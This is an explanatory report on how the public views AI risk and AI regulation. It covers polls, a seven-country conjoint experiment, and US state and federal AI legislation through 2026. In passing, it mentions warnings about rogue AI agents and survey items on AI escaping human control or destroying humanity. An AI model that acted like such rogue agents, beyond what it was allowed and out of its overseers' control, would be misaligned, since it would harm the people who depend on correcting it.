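In 2024, McClain and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. They found that 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely, while 18% of the public and 46% of experts thought it unlikely. Major harm includes many outcomes less severe than extinction, though. In Germany, Brauner and colleagues found that the public rated "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" as more likely than experts did.

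The public is more worried than the average expert, but experts disagree widely. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other subjects put it at 0.38%. These surveys are several years old and AI has changed quickly since, so expert opinion may have moved in either direction.

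Engineers could estimate how often a reactor valve fails, but nobody has a failure rate for AI systems more capable than any that exist. Each estimate of the risk from such systems therefore depends on arguments about how they would behave and whether people could correct them, so no calculation like the one for reactors can settle whether public worries match the risks.

One response is that the size of the possible loss makes up for its low probability. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, enough to justify a good deal of concern. But the same reasoning would justify concern about any catastrophe, however far-fetched, as long as someone assigned it a small probability. AI differs from the far-fetched cases because many people who build it take the danger seriously. That is a reason to consider concern about AI reasonable, though it depends on the same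 experts whose judgment is in doubt.

Neri and Cozman (2019), cited by Brauner and colleagues, argue that experts' public statements amplify awareness of threats such as extinction, and that this awareness may come more from those statements than from actual events. If the public's worry comes partly from experts, agreement between the two is not independent evidence of the risk.

### Does worry rise after something goes wrong?

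Slovic argued that an accident that kills nobody can still do great damage to an industry if people read it as a sign that nobody understands the system. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory may fit the rise in fear of self-driving cars after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe.

The record shows no such pattern for AI in general. Concern in Pew's yearly series jumped before August 2023 and has barely moved since. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The warnings about rogue agents came between the two polls, and the share answering "more harm" went from 55% to 53%. The question was about daily life, so someone newly frightened of rogue agents could have given the same answer as before.

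Worry about jobs has moved more, rising seven points in Pew's surveys between August 2024 and June 2026, well beyond the margin of error. The gap in young people's employment was widening during that time. Unemployment was low, though, so if people were responding to the labour market, they were responding to the part that affects new entrants, or to headlines about layoffs.

The evidence that news coverage drives public opinion of AI is thin. Brauner and colleagues cite a study of three decades of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which found that the coverage was more positive than negative and became more frequent after 2009. Neither that study nor the one of headlines around ChatGPT's launch measured whether readers changed their minds.

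A better test would compare people who answered a poll the day before a serious incident with people who answered the same poll the day after, provided that the two groups are otherwise alike. Pew's June 2026 survey ran for only seven days, so a yearly series will rarely be under way when an incident happens. Weekly polls would be under way more often.

### Relying on AI too much

People who worry about AI in general can still overtrust it, in Lee and See's sense. Researchers can measure this with an experiment, but not with polls alone.

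In 2023, business researchers gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to get wrong. Consultants with access to the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. On a different set of tasks, which suited the model, it improved their work. The consultants' mistake was failing to notice where the model stopped being reliable, rather than trusting AI too much in general. That boundary will have moved with newer models, but it will be no easier to see.

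Polls offer only hints about ordinary users. Among chatbot users in February 2026, 20% used them for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support, according to The Next Web. Those figures may be too low, because the same article puts the share of users who look things up with a chatbot at 42%, which is strangely low. If the percentages actually refer to all adults, about four in ten users ask for medical advice.

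Whether that is overtrust depends on what people do with the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then sees a doctor has risked little. But people's stated caution is a poor guide to their behaviour. In August 2024, 63% of Americans told McClain and colleagues that they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them, and a question about one's health seems important.

Americans seem to be slowly raising their estimate of AI. Gallup found that they rated it worse than people at every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026, but the share calling it worse fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think it is about as good as a person. For driving, the crash record suggests that they should have moved further. The quality of AI's financial and medical advice depends on the model,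 the question and how carefully the user describes the problem, so a single rating can't be accurate for every case.

People may also rely on AI without knowing it. McClain and colleagues found that 27% of adults thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 79% of the experts thought Americans did. The experts were estimating other people's habits, but they know better than most people where AI is used. Two thirds of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and some of them are probably reading AI-written answers without realising it.

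## What rules do people want for AI, and how firm is that wish?

Most people want stricter rules for AI, and most still want them when pollsters say the rules would slow the technology down. But few rank AI among the issues that decide their vote, and many have no opinion on which government should write the rules.

### Six polls and their sponsors

A poll's sponsor may want a particular answer, so agreement between polls with rival sponsors is better evidence than any single poll. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a progressive project that also publishes advice on political messages. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports a survey for a broadcaster with a largely conservative audience, though a Democratic and a Republican polling firm direct it together. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data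 Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in AI.

The other three have no obvious stake in the answer. Quinnipiac University runs its own poll, and YouGov names no outside client for its survey. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC.

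| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| YouGov, April 2026 | Should AI be more or less regulated? | 75% more, 4% less |
| Balara, May 2026 | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very urgent |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
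| Vigers and Lall | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development is slower? | 80% keep rules, 9% go faster |
| Labow, September 2026 | How important should it be for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |

Only Navigator and YouGov asked directly whether people want more regulation, and their results differ by 9 points. Differences in samples and answer options probably explain most of the gap. The higher figures come from questions that describe the rules in attractive terms. Quinnipiac got its highest result, 91%, when it asked about the importance of establishing "guardrails", a word few people would oppose.

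Support for more regulation in Navigator's polls rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. The rise is probably real, because the margin of error on the change is 4.4 points if the October poll's margin was about the same as December's 3.1 points. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent AI users and even 57% of people who said they love the technology.

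### An experiment in seven countries

A poll question about regulation can't show which features of a rule people care about. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, separated the features with a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between proposals whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 through online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

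Respondents read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in one field, either the workplace, policing or warfare. They then saw three pairs of proposals for regulating AI in that field and picked the one they preferred from each pair. Everyone did this for all three fields, in random order, so each person judged nine pairs. Three features of each proposal varied:

- its purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation in AI)
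- who would develop it (government authorities or technology firms)
- its level (national or international)

Because chance set the features, any difference in how often people chose safety proposals and innovation proposals must come from the purpose.

Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. These figures understate the preference. In about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice couldn't reveal anything about safety. Those pairs add exactly 50% to the average, and the whole 6-point lead over 50% comes from the other 57% of pairs:

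50 + 6 / 0.57 = 60.5%

When one proposal in the experiment promised safety and the other innovation, respondents chose safety about 60% of the time. That is a clear preference, but well below the 80% of American voters who told Fox News in May that protecting the public interest should come before promoting innovation. The mix of countries doesn't explain the difference, because Americans were among the respondents who cared most about safety. People probably give safety less weight when a proposal has other features to consider.

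The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. By the same calculation, each comes to about 53% against 47%. Respondents picked the first proposal 56% of the time, so the order on the screen influenced them more than who would write the rules or whether the rules would be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg's random assignment keeps this order effect from distorting the averages.

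The preference for government rules was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third fields people considered than in the first. Since it averaged only about 3 points overall, people must have started with almost no preference and formed one as they considered more fields. The preference for safety was about the same throughout, which suggests that people already held it.

### Exceptions in China, Brazil and the United States

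The table gives the results by country.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | safety, strongly | government | international |
| Germany | safety, strongly | government | international |
| United States | safety, strongly | government | no clear preference |
| Brazil | safety | firms, slightly | international |
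| South Africa | safety | no clear preference | international |
| India | safety, modestly | no clear preference | international |
| China | safety, but not statistically significant | government | national |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that China and the United States are less keen on international rules because they lead in AI, and that people accept rules written by firms where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Brazil fits the second explanation, since only 36% of Brazilians told Pew in 2025 that they trusted their own country to regulate AI. India doesn't, because Indians in the experiment had no clear preference for government over firms even though 89% of Indians in the Pew survey trusted their country to regulate AI.

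The Indian result is also one of the least certain. Few Indians with little schooling joined the online panel, so the survey company counted some of them 17 times as heavily as the average respondent. The standard deviation of the weights was 2.39 and their mean was 1, which gives a design effect of

1 + 2.39² = 6.7

Because India's survey weights were so uneven, its 2,060 interviews were about as precise as 310 from a simple random sample. South Africa's weights were almost as uneven. The American weights varied little, so the finding that Americans preferred neither national nor international rules is better established.

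People favoured government over firms to set the rules for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's weapons threaten another.

Thirty-nine percent of respondents failed an attention check that told them to ignore a question about news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Excluding these respondents made the preferences for government and international rules only slightly stronger, so inattention doesn't explain why those preferences were weak.

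The experiment also included 1,632 people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. Their preference for safety was about 8.5 points weaker than that of people with none of those advantages, and their preference for government over firms was about 8.6 points stronger. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, the people who write AI policy, who mostly come from that group, may underestimate how much others care about safety.

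### Would people accept a cost?

Most people still support rules for AI in polls that mention a drawback. Two of the polls in the first table mention slower development, and at least 80% still chose the rules. A December 2025 Fox News poll asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred the careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

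Poll questions that ask people to choose between safety rules and faster AI development are easier to answer than they look, because many people want both the rules and slower development. In Labow's poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down.

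A harder question would name something respondents themselves would have to give up. Half of the people in the Navigator poll chose AI's effect on health and science, such as new treatments, as one of the two things that made them most hopeful. A pollster could ask whether they would still want strict rules if these delayed a cancer drug by two years, but none of these polls asked anything similar. The conjoint experiment didn't either, because its proposals to strengthen safety did not include giving up innovation.

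Vigers and Lall found that 79% of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep the rules even if that slowed development. At least 59% (80 + 79 − 100) therefore held both views. They may believe that careful development will keep the country ahead, or they may never have had to choose. A legislator can't tell from these answers which they would give up first.

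About eight in ten voters took the cautious side both times Fox asked, but which age group was more cautious changed with the wording. In December, when the question mentioned China, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour a careful approach. In May, when it set the public interest against "innovation", 66% of voters under 30 chose the public interest, compared with 88% of the older group. Perhaps older voters worry more about China and younger ones find "innovation" more appealing, but the two questions differ in too many ways to be sure.

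### Do people just agree?

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster proposes, could inflate support for almost any rule. In the conjoint experiment, people also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. People may prefer almost any regulation to none, or they may just tend to rate any proposal favorably.

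YouGov's results suggest that acquiescence isn't the main reason for the high figures. Its question about regulation offered a scale from "much more" to "much less" rather than a statement to agree with, and 75% of respondents wanted more, including 48% who wanted much more. YouGov also asked whether people would support the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws (preemption). If people simply agreed with proposals, a majority should have supported it, but 31% did and 40% opposed it.

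Another 30% weren't sure about preemption, compared with 11% who weren't sure whether AI should be more regulated. People know they want more rules, and far fewer have thought about who should have the power to make them. Opponents of preemption made up 56% of those who took a side, but a campaign that won over the undecided could easily reverse that majority.

Polls that give people little room to express doubt make their views on AI rules look firmer than they are. In a Fox News poll in May, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently, leaving nobody undecided. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and six in ten Republicans wanted independence. Gallup asked about AI development, not regulation, and offered more choices. It found that 42% favoured working with a broad coalition of allies, 19% with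 a few close allies and 14% alone, while a quarter chose none of these. The different subject explains some of the gap between the 49% and the 14% who favoured acting alone, but the extra choices probably explain more.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. It affects whether politicians risk anything by ignoring a majority. A legislator can safely vote against what 75% of voters want if hardly any of them will remember the vote on election day.

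How prominent an issue AI appears to be depends on how many issues people may name. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports what the Republican polling firm Cygnal found about why people voted as they did in the November midterms. Navigator lets people pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues they thought would matter most to voters.

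| Question | Share naming AI | Share naming the cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest problem, in one's own words (Gallup, April–October 2026) | 1% or less (all computers and technology) | 17% |
| What drove your vote (Mills, November 2026) | 1% | – |
| Voters' top three, as staffers see it (Punchbowl News, April 2026) | 6% | 93% |
| Top five priorities (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 21% | 61% |

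Even the 21% is modest. If Navigator's list had twenty issues, people picking five at random would choose AI 25% of the time. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

AI is becoming a more important issue to Americans, though. The share who put it among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest increase of any issue Navigator tested. It is now level with crime and taxes. Gallup's figure has stayed at 1% or less over the same months, which is consistent with Navigator's because an issue can enter many people's top five without becoming anyone's top concern. Ten of the 14 points came after the August poll,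 around the time of the warnings about rogue AI agents. An election campaign was also under way, so it isn't clear that the warnings caused the rise.

Congressional staff seem to have judged voters correctly. Only 6% of staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican staff. That gave members of Congress little electoral reason to act on AI in 2026.

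Voters acted very differently when they had to decide on data centres. Jones (2026) found in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre being built near them, and 48% were strongly opposed. Mills reports that on the day of the midterms, the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

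A ballot measure works even for an issue that is a low priority for voters, because they vote on that issue alone. When they choose between candidates for Congress, they have to weigh AI against prices, health care and everything else. That is probably why AI came last in Cygnal's poll even though the same respondents listed AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

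The local votes are still weak evidence of what rules people want for AI itself. The measures were on the ballot in places where residents had already organised, and people worried about electricity bills and water as well as technology. Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, recalled people in focus groups asking why anyone needed more data centres when GPS and Netflix already worked well.

### Wanting rules but not trusting the government

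In January 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had some or a great deal. Four months later, 77% said it was urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. If opinion didn't change much in between, at least 40% of voters (77 + 63 − 100) held both views.

Most of the contradiction disappears because one question is about whether companies need rules and the other is about how well the present government would make them. People who distrust companies have a reason to want rules even if they expect the rules to be poor. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Some of the 63% may also have meant that the government would do too little, and 68% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that it had already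 done too little.

Lundgren and Tallberg have the best evidence that wanting AI regulated is separate from wanting government to regulate it. In the seven countries they studied, people who trusted their government were no more likely than others to agree that AI requires regulation, after controlling for age, education and other characteristics. But they more strongly preferred government authorities over technology firms as regulators. Even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred rules written by government.

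In a German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews conducted in June 2023 with 1,506 people. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on which parties people supported and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI law was too strict, appropriate or not strict enough. Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of political ideology, but they measured it by views on inequality and public ownership, which may be a poor measure of party loyalty. Neither study followed people over time, so neither can show whether a bad law would make people give up on regulation.

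Confidence in the federal government also depends on who runs it. Republicans and Democrats switched positions after 2024, but the national figure barely reflects this. Fox News found that the share without confidence had been largely steady since 2023, even though in January 2026 supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in which a majority (57%) had confidence.

### Whom do people want as the regulator?

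Independent experts came first in two polls that offered them as an option. Navigator asked people to choose up to three regulators they would trust most, and 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the AI industry. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, got 33%. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted none of the options. Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, and 72% said independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself.

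In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should regulate AI, 61% chose some part of government, with 26% naming state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The technology industry was the most common single answer at 28%, but the poll split government into three options and kept industry as one. Some people who chose the industry may have wanted expertise, since the poll didn't offer independent experts as an option.

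In May, 54% of voters said the industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, and 51% said the same of the federal government. Respondents could choose both, and some may have taken "responsibility" to mean blame for harm more than the power to write rules. Gallup asked more clearly who should make the rules. In its poll, 54% wanted the government to create them, 53% wanted companies to work together on a shared set, and only 16% thought each company should be allowed to make its own.

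Experts may appeal to people partly because they aren't identified with a party. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, and in Labow's poll 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job with it. The phrase "independent experts" may also simply sound good. Pollsters don't say who would appoint or pay them, so each respondent can imagine experts who share their views.

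Taken together, the polls show that Americans favour safety standards that companies must meet by law, with outside experts testing powerful systems before release. They also prefer a specialised regulator to Congress or the White House, though less clearly, since only a third of Navigator's respondents chose a new agency. Few want each company to write its own rules. Americans have no settled preference between federal and state law, or between national and international rules.

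But experts can't entirely replace the government. An outside tester can stop a company from releasing a dangerous system only if a law gives the tester that power or requires the company to obey. People who trust experts more than politicians would still need politicians to pass that law, protect the testers from pressure and fund their work so that they don't depend on the companies.

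## Has public distrust changed American AI law?

Public distrust has changed where companies can build data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Its effect on laws about AI itself is much harder to find. California and New York now regulate the largest AI developers, and Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws. Most voters would probably approve of both, but lobbying and the interests of state politicians explain these outcomes at least as well as public opinion does.

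### When does opinion move policy?

In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien studied American opinion on government spending. He proposed that people who say they want "more" or "less" of something are comparing the policy they have with the policy they want:

demand for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 6 out of 10 and the present rules are at 2, so demand for stricter rules is 4. If politicians raise the rules to 4, demand falls to 2, although nobody's ideal has changed. Wlezien found this pattern in public opinion on defence and on a group of social programs. In later work with Stuart Soroka, he found that policy also follows opinion, mainly on issues people care about. For AI, the model predicts that laws will become stricter while demand is high, and that demand will then fall, provided voters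 notice the laws.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) gives more weight to lobbying. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters cared about the subject and legislators relied on the managers' expertise. He calls this "quiet politics". When an issue became prominent, business lost much of that advantage. Hardly any Americans name AI as the country's biggest problem, so the theory predicts that companies will shape most AI laws but start losing wherever voters pay attention.

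Neither theory implies that a popular proposal will usually pass. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to national policy between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. Congress's failure to pass the AI safety rules most voters want is therefore not unusual.

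It is also hard to show that a popular law passed because it was popular. Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this in New Mexico by polling voters about a spending proposal and giving a random half of the members of the state's House of Representatives the results for their own districts. Members who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. For AI laws, the evidence is weaker and consists of politicians' statements, the timing of their decisions, and who lobbied them.

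### California's veto and the law that followed

The first big test was California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

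Polls on the bill had opposite results depending on who paid for them. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found in late August that 70% of Californians were in favour and 13% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents in its question that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that jobs might leave the state.

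A 42-point gap in support suggests that many people had no opinion of SB 1047 until a pollster described it. They may well have wanted AI safety rules in general, but Newsom could expect few of them to punish him for rejecting this bill.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Its supporters included the Hollywood actors' union, Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California.

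A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The largest developers must now publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

Public concern can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI barely changed between the summers of 2024 and 2025, but the second bill was different. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed it. Wiener based SB 53 on their report, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Congress had also still not passed an AI safety law, which gave California a reason to act regardless of the polls.

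Public opinion may still explain why Newsom wanted some AI safety law to sign. When he vetoed SB 1047, he promised to work on one, and a governor with national ambitions had reason to keep that promise. But the companies strongly influenced what the law required, as Culpepper's theory predicts.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. As passed, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Supporters cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. The institute had a stake in the result, as it did in California.

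Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken the bill. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, paid for advertisements against it. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The agreement cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts, and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. New York kept one rule stricter than California's, which gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

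Hochul's signing is better evidence of political will than SB 53. About a week earlier, President Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws, and a committee funded by the AI industry had already said it would spend money to defeat Bores. Hochul signed anyway, but only after the companies had obtained most of what they wanted. She may have been responding to voters, to the legislature, or to California's standard, which large developers already had to meet.

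### Has demand for regulation fallen in those states?

If the thermostat model applies, people living under the new laws should be less likely to ask for more regulation. The closest thing to a test is *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October 2026. Nationally, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The figure was 80% in the West, which includes California, and 77% in the Northeast, which includes New York, compared with 75% in the Midwest and 73% in the South.

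That is the reverse of what the model predicts, but the test is crude. Regions are much larger than states, and respondents may have taken "the government" to mean the one in Washington. Party also matters, since 86% of Democrats gave this answer, compared with 68% of Republicans. Probably few Californians have heard of SB 53, and a law can't satisfy people who don't know about it.

National opinion fits the model slightly better. Navigator's polls found that support for more regulation grew while the federal government was trying to weaken state rules. But the summer's warnings about rogue AI agents are at least as good an explanation for that growth as a presidential order that few voters paid attention to.

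### Why did the Senate vote 99 to 1?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the pause to federal money for broadband. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause.

In a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which was campaigning against the pause, opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had pushed for the pause. The companies lost the vote even though few Americans were following one clause of an enormous bill, which counts against the idea that companies win when voters aren't paying attention.

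They lost because their opponents were also organised. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against the pause, and 17 Republican governors had signed another. Child safety groups and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also opposed it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticised the ten-year pause in a newspaper article, so the industry was divided. State officials had reason to defend their own powers, whatever their voters thought of AI.

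Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee made the decisive move when she withdrew from a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz a day after agreeing to it. The compromise would have cut the pause to five years and exempted some child safety laws. Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed protections of its own, such as a law on children's online safety. She also had a local reason, since Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

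Once Blackburn had changed sides, the pause had no chance and even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed it. Some may have thought about how a vote against child safety would look in a campaign advertisement, so public opinion could have influenced them without any voter raising the issue. But Blackburn's public statements point to concern about child safety and state powers rather than distrust of AI in general.

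### Child safety laws

American politicians have passed laws about AI most readily on child safety and sexual abuse. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2, and large technology companies, including Meta and Google, supported it.

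Two California bills on companion chatbots show how company opposition can affect legislation. On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of these chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. On the same day he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Technology trade groups had campaigned against the bill. Newsom said its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on children using these products.

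Parents' fears were the same for both bills, so they can't explain the different outcomes. The companies' opposition is a better explanation, though Newsom may also have sincerely objected to the breadth of AB 1064.

### Preemption by order and by bargain

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Republicans were circulating new language to block state AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out in early December.

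Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. It also directed officials to draft a proposal for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety and, for the most part, on data centres. State laws on these subjects had the most support. The White House may have exempted them to avoid a fight with public opinion, or with the Republican governors and senators who had defeated the pause in July.

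In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and put federal rules in their place. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law.

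The draft met opposition within hours. Tech Times reported that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to its freeze on state laws. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

YouGov's April poll had found no majority for or against preemption, so public opinion did not help either side much. The poll question also did not ask whether respondents would accept a three-year freeze in return for audits. But Congress could still pass a federal law with little pressure from voters, because companies want a single national rulebook and members who want safety rules can offer them one in exchange.

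Pressure on Congress did grow over the summer. By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but did not expect to move quickly (McDaniel, 2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*). Members had introduced dozens of bills by then, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the number of bills is better evidence of what members want voters to see than of what will pass.

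### The bill to ban superintelligence

The most ambitious of these bills came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argued in November that the act's definitions would make some existing AI systems illegal.

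Polls give the bill some support, but less than its backers might hope. A 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which offered slowing down as a separate option, fewer than a third wanted companies to stop.

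Nothing shows that the two sponsors were responding to those polls. Sanders had criticised technology companies and their wealth for years, and the bill appeared soon after the warnings about rogue agents. Those warnings could have moved him without any change in public opinion. Republicans controlled both chambers, so the bill had almost no chance of passing, and companies had little reason to fight it hard. In November, after Democrats won control of the next Congress, Casar said his priority was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. The wider ban seems to have looked too hard to pass even with a Democratic majority.

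### Money in the midterms

Companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks supported candidates from both parties.

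The table lists some of the races they and smaller AI groups entered, using figures from Stan and from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1m against Alex Bores, Public First about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future groups spent $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
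| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1m for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
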